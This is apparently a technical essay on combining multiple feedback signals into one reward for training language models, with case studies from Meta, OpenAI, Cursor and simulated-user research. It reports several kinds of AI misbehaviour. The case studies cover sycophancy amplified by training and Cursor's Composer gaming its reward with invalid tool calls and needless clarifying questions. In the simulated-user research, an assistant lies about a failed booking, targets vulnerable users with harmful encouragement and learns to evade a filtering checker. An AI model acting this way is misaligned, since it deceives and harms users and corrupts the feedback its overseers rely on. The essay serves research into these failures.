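A suitable scalar reward exists as long as the developer's preferences meet the four conditions, no matter how many signals describe an outcome or how many factors underlie those signals. This would be true even if parallel analysis found five factors in the developer's logs.

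A weighted sum needs a further condition, because its average doesn't depend on which signals are high together. Suppose that under one policy, half of the drafts score 1 on both the rating and the share kept, and the other half score 0 on both. Under another policy, half score 1 on the rating and 0 on the share kept, and the other half score the reverse. Both signals average 0.5 under either policy, so every weighted sum treats the policies as equal. A developer who wants drafts that are both liked and usable would prefer the first policy. A weighted sum is accurate only if the developer is indifferent in all such cases, a condition decision theorists call additive independence.

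Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, uses a weaker condition called utility independence. It requires that preferences between gambles on one signal stay the same whatever the fixed level of the others. The pleased and angry users violate even this, since the preference for long conversations reverses. The wedding speech need not violate it. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derive additive, multiplicative and more general formulas from conditions of this type. For two signals $x$ and $y$, a simple non-additive example is

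$$u = 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy.$$

The two extreme drafts each have a utility of 0.30, and the balanced draft has 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35. Adding one term is enough to give the balanced draft the highest utility.

### Strict priorities and limits

Some goals break the four conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a rule they call Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. This violates continuity, because a developer following the rule must prefer a mediocre safe answer to a brilliant one with even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, preferences correspond to a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. Under Safety First, the list starts with safety, and usefulness matters only when two options are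 equally safe.

A single number can approximate Safety First with a large penalty for dangerous answers. If a dangerous answer loses 1,000 points and usefulness varies between 0 and 1, the assistant may accept an extra risk of just under one in 1,000 for the greatest possible gain in usefulness. A larger penalty lowers the risk it will accept, but never to zero. Most developers probably want something closer to a large penalty than to Safety First, which would rank an assistant that refuses everything above a useful one with a tiny extra risk.

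A single number can more easily give one signal priority over another when the signals have only a few levels. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, scores the final answer from 0 to 1 and adds 0.25 times a measure of search progress, also from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one, which gets at most 0.25. But when both answers are partly correct, the less correct one can get the higher reward. An answer that scores 0.6 with no progress gets 0.60, while one that scores 0.4 with full progress gets 0.65.

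Formulas designed to enforce a priority can also reverse it. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and checks them against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary criteria. Otherwise it counts all nine. Taken literally, this formula gives 5 points to an idea that meets every primary criterion and 7 to one that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones. A weighted sum with 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would keep the intended order, because the four secondary criteria together would be worth less than a single primary criterion.

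Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a company wants the highest average rating while keeping complaints at or below 10 percent of answers. Model A has an average rating of 3 and a complaint rate of 10 percent. Model B has a rating of 4 but a complaint rate of 20 percent, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a cautious model with a rating of 2 and no complaints handles half of the traffic alongside either model. With A, the overall rating is 2.5 and the complaint rate is 5 percent. With B, the overall rating is 3 and the complaint rate is 10 percent, so the company prefers B. Adding the same model to both options reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can fall outside the theory.

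### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that tries to minimise hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to mislead thieves. They treat reward as a single number and argue that it can represent many kinds of goals, including "weighted combinations of objectives". They also mention thumbs-up and clickthrough as possible sources of reward.

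Vamplew and colleagues replied that intelligent agents need several rewards. Like the balanced draft example, some of their objections are about weighted sums. These objections are correct, but they don't refute Silver and colleagues, who offered weighted combinations only as one example of what a scalar can express. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities. This objection is stronger, though it matters only if someone has such priorities.

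Another objection, from Vamplew and colleagues, is that the right trade-off between goals keeps changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. In chat, suppose two answers have equal ratings, but one was followed by a long conversation and the other by a short one. The chatbot's developer may prefer the answer with the shorter conversation for a coding problem and the one with the longer conversation for Spanish practice. A reward that depends only on rating and conversation length must rank the two answers the same way in both cases, so no fixed function of those two signals can match both preferences.

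The solution is to include the context in the function, for instance by weighting conversation length differently for each kind of task. The output is still one number for each answer. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise argues that having many drives doesn't rule out a scalar reward for animals, because the state can include weights that depend on context. It finds the difficulty in goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level, where the best policy may have to be random.

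The reward still can't adjust to context that the developer can't observe, such as whether someone who asks for help with a program wants it fixed quickly or wants to learn how to fix it.

Bowling and colleagues examined a related idea, the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward. They prove that this works with a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if the preferences meet the four conditions above and a fifth. The fifth is that adding a given step before any two continuations multiplies the difference in their values by a fixed number from 0 to 1.

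A developer's preference for a consistent tone violates this condition. The assistant's second reply is better if it matches the tone of the first, whether that was formal or casual. Scoring each reply separately can't represent this preference, for the same reason that adding mood and turns couldn't represent the pleased and angry users. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards of this type can't express some tasks and gives efficient methods for identifying those tasks. In chat, this limitation is usually easy to fix, because a reward model can score each reply with the whole conversation so far as input.

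*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that combining goals with different time horizons can also require a reward that depends on history. Suppose immediate satisfaction loses half its value with each day of delay and lasting benefit loses a tenth. If the two count equally today, lasting benefit counts about 19 times as much for results that arrive in five days. A reward that stays consistent with these weights has to keep track of how much time has passed.

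The formal results support Silver and colleagues more than the title *Scalar reward is not enough* suggests, provided that the scalar can be non-linear and can use the context. But Silver and colleagues mainly argued that maximising a simple reward could produce intelligent behaviour, and they think many different rewards would work, such as one for collecting round pebbles. A company that merges feedback signals needs a reward that ranks answers correctly, and an assistant could become very capable by maximising a reward that doesn't.

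### Weights as value judgements

When all the signals reflect one preference, the developer can find the best weights by measuring how accurately each signal reflects it. When the signals reflect several things that people want, the developer also has to decide how much each one matters.

The weights in the kettle example already reflect such a decision. The rating has a weight of 0.4, and the chance that the user continues has a weight of 0.2. Raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore makes up for a rating that is 0.35 lower, or 1.4 stars if 0 stands for one star and 1 for five. The developer has to decide whether this is a fair trade.

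If a developer takes the weights from the first principal component instead of choosing them, the reward can rank a worse answer above a better one. For two standardized signals, this component is their sum if the correlation is positive and their difference if it is negative. Suppose helpfulness and safety have a correlation of 0.01 in one month and −0.01 in the next. The component adds them in the first month and subtracts one from the other in the second, and which one it subtracts is arbitrary. If it subtracts safety, an answer that scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety gets 0.3, while an answer that is better on both, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, gets −0.1.

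Giving a negative weight to something the developer wants also removes the guarantee of a Pareto-optimal result. For this reason, *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reduces many rewards to a few, requires nonnegative weights. In one of its experiments, methods without this restriction found no useful set of trade-offs.

The first component can also give almost no weight to something important because it is rare, since its weights don't depend on how serious each signal is. Suppose half of all answers lead to a follow-up message and one in 10,000 leads to a report of serious harm. Even if everyone who reports harm leaves without sending another message, the first component of the raw signals gives the absence of a report about 1/5,000 of the weight it gives a follow-up message. If the developer standardizes the signals first, both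 get the same weight, but harm reports vary so little that a single report counts as much as 50 missing follow-up messages.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that the engineers who build a system usually shouldn't choose its trade-offs alone, because they are rarely ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for how others use it. They want developers to keep the rewards separate so that other people can see what a system traded away and change the balance later. This is a good argument even when a suitable scalar exists, because nobody can tell from the totals alone what effect different weights would have had.

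The judgement is harder when the weights also determine whose reactions count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* treats learning a reward from many people as a problem of voting theory, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model violates some of that theory's basic requirements.

### Standardising within a group

Even with well-chosen weights, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, removes more information after adding the signals together. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt. The method calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

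Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers and two signals that are each 0 or 1. The table shows the resulting totals.

| Totals of the two answers | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

An answer that wins on both signals gets exactly as much reinforcement as one that wins on only one. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more, and they standardise each signal separately before adding them together.

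Some of this loss would occur even if the signals were not merged. With two answers, the advantages are always −0.71 and 0.71 unless the rewards tie, so GRPO would also treat a small difference in a single rating the same as a large one. In larger groups, GRPO preserves the relative distances between the totals and loses only their overall scale.

The last row shows a loss that does come from merging. The two answers may have the same total because one got a thumbs-up and the other was used without changes. Neither gets any push, although they differ on both signals. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would distinguish a pair with totals of 0 and 1 from a pair with totals of 0 and 2, but it wouldn't help when the two totals are equal.

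Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the developer's weights. Suppose all the answers in a group have the same rating $c$, and the reward adds a small bonus $\alpha p_i$ for the chance $p_i$ that the user continues. If $\bar p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the average and standard deviation of this chance in the group, the advantage is

$$\frac{(c + \alpha p_i) - (c + \alpha \bar p)}{\alpha\,\sigma_p} = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{\sigma_p}.$$

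The weight $\alpha$ has disappeared. On every prompt where the ratings tie, a developer who sets it to 0.001, intending engagement only as a tie-breaker, gets the same advantages as one who sets it to 1. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* presents this as a benefit, since its bonus for progress lets the model learn from groups in which all the final answers score the same, but the same effect could be harmful for engagement.

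The weights can mislead even without an exact tie. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that high-variance signals can dominate the total whatever their intended weights. Suppose the rating has a weight of 0.8 and continuation has a weight of 0.2, but within a typical group the standard deviation is 0.02 for the ratings and 0.4 for the chances of continuation. The rating then contributes a spread of 0.016 to the total and continuation contributes 0.08, so continuation has five times the influence on which answers the model learns to prefer, despite having a quarter of the weight.

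## What happened when models were trained on merged signals

Suppose an assistant writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer trains it on the one with the highest reward. If the rewards are normally distributed, that answer's reward is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the reward and another property are jointly normal, the property changes on average by 1.77 standard deviations times its correlation with the reward. A quality that correlates with the reward at 0.6 rises by 1.06 standard deviations, and one that correlates at −0.3 falls by 0.53. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance, so a developer could easily overlook it in the original data.

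Adding a signal to the reward changes these correlations. In the table, the developer starts with a rating and adds a second signal that has the same weight and spread but is uncorrelated with the rating.

| Reward | Correlation with quality | Rise in quality from picking the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Rating plus a signal that correlates with quality at 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
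| Rating plus a signal that correlates with quality at −0.3 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The reward itself rises by 1.77 standard deviations in every row, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell which addition helped.

In the last row, the problem is one bad signal, which the developer can fix by changing its weight. Subtracting half the signal from the rating would raise quality by 1.18. Merging itself is the problem when no fixed weight suits every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are language practice and half are coding, and the chance that the user continues correlates with quality at 0.5 in language practice and at −0.5 in coding. The best fixed weight for continuation is zero, and quality rises by 1.06. If the developer could add continuation in language practice and subtract it in coding, quality would rise by 1.38. To tell these two problems apart in practice, we would need models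 trained on each signal alone and on sums with different weights, plus a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward.

### Rewards that favour agreement

Picking the highest-reward answer from 16 samples makes an answer at the 95th percentile of reward about 7 times as likely and the very best answer 16 times as likely, while an average answer is almost never chosen. The effect on a behaviour therefore depends on how common it is among the highest-reward answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any behaviour and derive a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the ideal case, that training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

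Suppose 10 percent of an assistant's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers score 0.5 higher on average than other answers, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Flattery then accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in the reward, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of flattering answers to 23 percent, and training with $\beta = 0.25$ raises it to 45 percent.

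Training can also make flattering answers more common when their average reward is lower. Suppose that they instead score 0.5 lower on average but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces their share from 10 to 8 percent. With $\beta = 0.25$, it raises their share to 34 percent, because a few flattering answers have extremely high rewards. A developer who tried only the gentler training, with $\beta = 1$, would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

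Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a response. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The researchers also generated several answers to each question with an ordinary assistant and selected the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the average reward favoured it and fell on the others. This result was not automatic, because they had measured the average rewards on a different model's answers. But they tested reward models one at a time, so the experiment shows how optimisation enlarges a bias in one reward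 and doesn't test the effect of merging.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues chose Love as a reward partly because it predicts whether new users stay, although only about 0.1 percent of messages get one. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for differences such as the number of prompts. With each 10-percentage-point increase in Loves, the odds of staying were 1.08 times as high. The same increase gave figures of 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. For someone with a 50 percent chance of staying, odds 1.08 times as high correspond to a chance of about 52 percent.

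Because these figures compare users rather than answers, they may only reflect that people who already like the assistant react more and stay longer.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted Loves. Training repeatedly selected the best of four answers and penalised drift from the original model. They then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

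| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At these Love rates, a million prompts would produce about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 Loves. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 9.7 percent increase runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one user can send many. The 28 percent increase is much more certain.

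The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would change them to 0.6 and 2.2 percent. Differences between scores are more informative. If one answer scores 0.25 higher than another, the helpfulness model predicts that an annotator would prefer it about 56 percent of the time.

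Training can amplify a small pattern in the data, as it did with goodbyes. Users often give a Love at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the model with the highest Love weight said "bye" about four times as often as the baseline. Both models trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation in the paper, a model answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. In another, the model with the highest Love weight repeatedly says goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

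But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28 percent increase. Even if answers with "bye" kept their doubled Love rate, the extra goodbyes would raise the overall rate by only about 2 percent. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, since it was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the answers did not get longer.

The reward model also predicted Loves fairly well. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained on Loves, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in the Love rate in A/B tests. For the two Love-trained models, its average prediction rose by 18 and 33 percent, both within the confidence intervals for the actual increases. So the main weakness was probably the signal. The Love model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

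Since only the Love weight differed, we can attribute the changes to the added reward. We learn less about merging, because each reward had its own set of prompts. On the Love prompts, only the predicted Love counted, so a pointless goodbye lost no reward for being unhelpful. Adding the two rewards on every answer might have prevented some of the goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Loves only when the helpfulness score is high.

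It is also unclear whether helpfulness dropped because training for Love makes answers less helpful or only because the extra weight on Love left less of the training for helpfulness. A fourth version with the same extra weight on a reward unrelated to Love or helpfulness could have separated these effects.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

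The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, fresher data and other improvements, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

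The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured preferences between side-by-side answers and patterns of use, as well as thumbs, which the developers had just added to the reward. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up in the training data, they will probably do the same in the test.

OpenAI's account establishes that the update included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the released model was more sycophantic, and that tests before release missed this. OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. In an early assessment, it says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback likely amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

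Press coverage left out some of this uncertainty. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the system for handling thumbs weakened the main signal. OpenAI said it believed that the changes, taken together, had weakened it.

OpenAI could have tested its explanation by training a version of the model with each combination of the changes. For thumbs, memory and fresher data, that would take eight versions, including one with none of the changes. OpenAI doesn't mention such an experiment in its account or give the weights of the rewards.

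The explanation is still plausible, and a small calculation shows why. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. For a weighted sum of signals $s_i$ and weak optimisation, Shapira and colleagues' result implies

$$\text{change in the share of flattering answers} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, s_i),$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when flattery goes with a higher signal and negative when it goes with a lower one. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.03 with the primary signal and 0.05 with thumbs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is −0.024 + 0.010 = −0.014, so training reduces flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.018 + 0.020 = 0.002, and training increases it. The users and their reactions are the same in both cases.

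Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, merging may not have been the problem. If users rate flattering answers higher on every kind of prompt, giving thumbs less weight or none would have been enough. But the company says thumbs are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If thumbs help catch errors in recipes but reward flattery in personal advice, any fixed weight would either waste useful feedback on recipes or encourage flattery in advice.

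### Live feedback on code

In a later post, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor say they train their coding model, Composer, directly on live feedback by turning users' responses into rewards. They can release a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a data science site, dates the post to March 2026.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' projects rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent. According to Daily Dose of DS, both are among the signals the reward is based on. So the improvements show that training moved the signals in the intended direction, but they aren't independent evidence that the code got better.

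Composer also found a way to avoid bad rewards. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the developers originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. If a kept edit gets a reward of 1, a rejected edit gets −1 and a question gets 0, then an edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept gets −0.2 on average. Asking a question therefore gets a higher reward, even when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits.

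Both problems came from answers that received no feedback, and could have occurred with a single signal. But merging can make such gaps harder to notice, because an answer with one signal missing still gets a total from the others.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Researchers can't ethically train a model to manipulate real users, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated users with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained assistant, with a method that needs only individual conversations labelled good or bad. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, received thumbs up or down, and was trained on the results.

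In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

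The researchers then set up the therapy users so that only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on it. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. An assistant that can tell the groups apart can please the vulnerable minority without losing any reward from the other users.

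Average scores easily hide this kind of harm. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the assistant could harm all of them and 98 percent of its answers would still look fine. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing publicly available safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved scores on the standard tests.

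This experiment comes closest to merging the signals, because the model learned from user approval and safety judgements together. But as in Meta's study, the two signals applied to different prompts. The safety data contained no judgements of the therapy answers, so the model could behave well on the safety prompts and still encourage drug use in therapy. Adding a good signal seems to do little unless it also covers the answers where the bad one is wrong.

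In another approach, a separate language model checked the same conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying and learned to discourage users from booking, which the checker was less likely to detect.

These experiments don't show how often thumbs ratings from real users reward harmful behavior. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they say their simulation of users who enjoy a harmful action is unrealistic. Except in the experiments with safety data and filtering, they studied one faulty signal and didn't test whether merging it with others reduced or increased the harm.

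### Combining six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents on separate signals and on combinations of them. They worked with ten simulated environments, including walking robots and driving tasks, in which they knew the true reward. From this reward and from expert agents, they generated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10 for short stretches of behaviour
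- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
- corrections, in which an expert does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

In one study, researchers trained a reward model on each of six kinds of feedback, then trained agents on each reward model alone and on the average of all six. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, agents trained on the average did as well as those trained on the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, which uses another simulated robot, they did no better than agents trained on a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the more certain reward models did not reliably solve the problem.

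In a smaller trial with HalfCheetah, the researchers put the predictions of two, three or four reward models on a common scale and averaged them. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its members alone. Corrections did worst of the feedback types used alone, and combinations of three did much better without them. The combination of four that the researchers tested included corrections and did relatively poorly.

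This is good evidence that combining signals can help when they reflect the same preference. Corrections seem to have done harm because they were a weak signal given too much weight, which a developer can fix by leaving them out. But the results come from one environment and only four training runs per condition. All the feedback came from one true reward or from experts trained on it, so the experiments can't show what happens when the signals reflect different preferences.

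Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well agents would do after training. In Ant, a four-legged robot, learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but agents trained on them did much worse than the experts. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower, but some agents did almost as well as the experts.

One reason may be that the researchers measured these correlations on recorded behaviour, and training can lead an agent to behave in ways the records don't cover. The best-of-16 calculation avoids this problem for a single round of selection because every candidate comes from the original model. It no longer applies after many rounds, because the correlation of 0.6 described the original model and the model has since changed.

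## Training that keeps the signals apart for longer

Training changes a model's answers, so signal weights chosen for the original model may not suit later versions. Developers can instead keep the signals separate for longer and merge them once they know more, such as what the user has asked or how far a rating has fallen. They still have to merge them eventually, because the assistant sends the user one answer and each training step makes an answer either more or less likely.

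### A floor under one signal

Suppose a developer wants as many thumbs-up as possible with an average rating of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant writes flattering and plain answers equally often. Flattering answers have a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up and an average rating of 0.4. Plain answers have a 0.6 chance and an average rating of 0.8. The assistant meets the 0.7 minimum if at most a quarter of its answers are flattering.

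Training on thumbs alone with $\beta = 0.1$ would make 95 percent of the answers flattering and lower the average rating to 0.42. The usual remedy is the Lagrangian method, which rewards the rating too but adjusts its weight during training. With $t$ for the thumb, $q$ for the rating and $b$ for the floor, the objective is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,t + \lambda\,(q - b)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

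The developer trains the policy to raise $L$ and, after each round, updates the weight $\lambda$, known as the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[q] - b)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the average rating is below the floor and falls, possibly to zero, while the average is above it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a general version with any number of signals and floors. The table follows the example with $\eta = 1$, assuming the developer fully retrains the model after each update.

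| Updates so far | Multiplier | Flattering answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 87% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 54% | 0.58 |
| Many | 1.02 | 25% | 0.70 |

At every stage, the reward for a single answer is in effect the weighted sum $t + \lambda q$, so a developer who had guessed the weight 1.02 at the start would have ended up with the same model. The floor is useful because the right weight can change. If users began to give every flattering answer a thumbs-up, a fixed weight of 1.02 would let the average rating fall to 0.61. With the floor, the multiplier would rise to about 1.27 and keep the average rating at 0.70. Han and colleagues suggest protecting helpfulness with a constraint like this when training on Meta's Love reactions.

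This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward generally can't rank all policies by such a goal. The weight of 1.02 ranks the best model first but puts some others in the wrong order. With the drift penalty included, a model that flatters 30 percent of the time scores 1.38 and one that never flatters scores 1.35, although only the second meets the floor.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the method to make a small language model more helpful while limiting harm. Helpfulness and harm are attributes of an answer rather than reactions to it, but the mathematics is the same. Asking annotators to compare answers separately for helpfulness and safety also produced more consistent data. They agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

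Dai and colleagues then compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, some fixed weight should lead to the same final model as the multiplier. The best fixed weight may have been between those they tested, or changing the weight during training may have led to a better solution.

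A floor on an average also allows bad individual answers. In the example, a quarter of the answers still have a rating of only 0.4. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the harm in every answer, but limited the average instead because the stricter limit was hard to guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Dai and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. For some signals, the developer wants a limit on the average. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of answers so that hard problems can get long ones.

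The multiplier can also make training unstable, because the model and the multiplier keep changing in response to each other. Li and colleagues show with simple equations that the two can spiral away from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution can grow by 0.5 percent per step, or about 64 percent in 100 steps. The average over all the steps may still be close to the solution, but the company releases the model from the last step. Li and colleagues propose updates that use a prediction of the next step, and prove that these settle at or near the solution under certain assumptions.

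Developers must also choose the step size. In one test in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), reducing it from 1 to 0.001 lowered a ranking-quality score from 0.711 to 0.488. With an extra penalty for violating the constraint, the score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

A limit can also be a ceiling that stops training from pushing a signal beyond the range where it is a good guide. Moskovitz uses constraints this way in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* and finds that the right ceilings depend on how the rewards correlate. A ceiling that works for thumbs alone may therefore be wrong once the developer adds continuation.

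### Weights that depend on the prompt

A multiplier adapts over time, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues, whose reward model predicts 19 kinds of rating, added a small network that sets the weights based on the prompt. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, while helpfulness should matter more for a maths problem. They trained the network on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

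The 19 predictions stay separate until the last step, when the weights combine them into one score per answer. On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers, the system scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The new system also learned from additional data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the weights by prompt.

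The network can only assign weights of zero or more. In the earlier example, adding continuation in language practice and subtracting it in coding raised quality by 1.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for the rating alone. Without negative weights, the network could at best give continuation zero weight in coding, for an average gain of 1.22. To get the full gain, the developer would have to include the reversed signal, the chance that the user stops, as another reward.

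### Standardising each signal before adding

GRPO standardises the total reward within each group of answers, which can cancel the developer's weights. Liu and colleagues avoid this with GDPO, which standardises each signal within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(s_k)}{\mathrm{sd}(s_k)}.$$

The method then rescales the sums $A_j$ across the whole batch of prompts. In the earlier example, continuation had five times the influence of the rating under GRPO, despite its smaller weight. Under GDPO, the rating has four times the influence of continuation, as the developer intended. A tiny weight on continuation also has only a tiny effect on prompts where the ratings tie, because the rescaling includes other prompts where the ratings differ.

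But the ratings in that example had a spread of only 0.02, which may be just error in the reward model, and GDPO enlarges it to the same size as a real difference. GDPO also doesn't prevent every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers, where two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. They say their method gives non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two standardised signals are exact opposites and add up to zero.

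In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The table shows results on problems from the AIME, a difficult competition.

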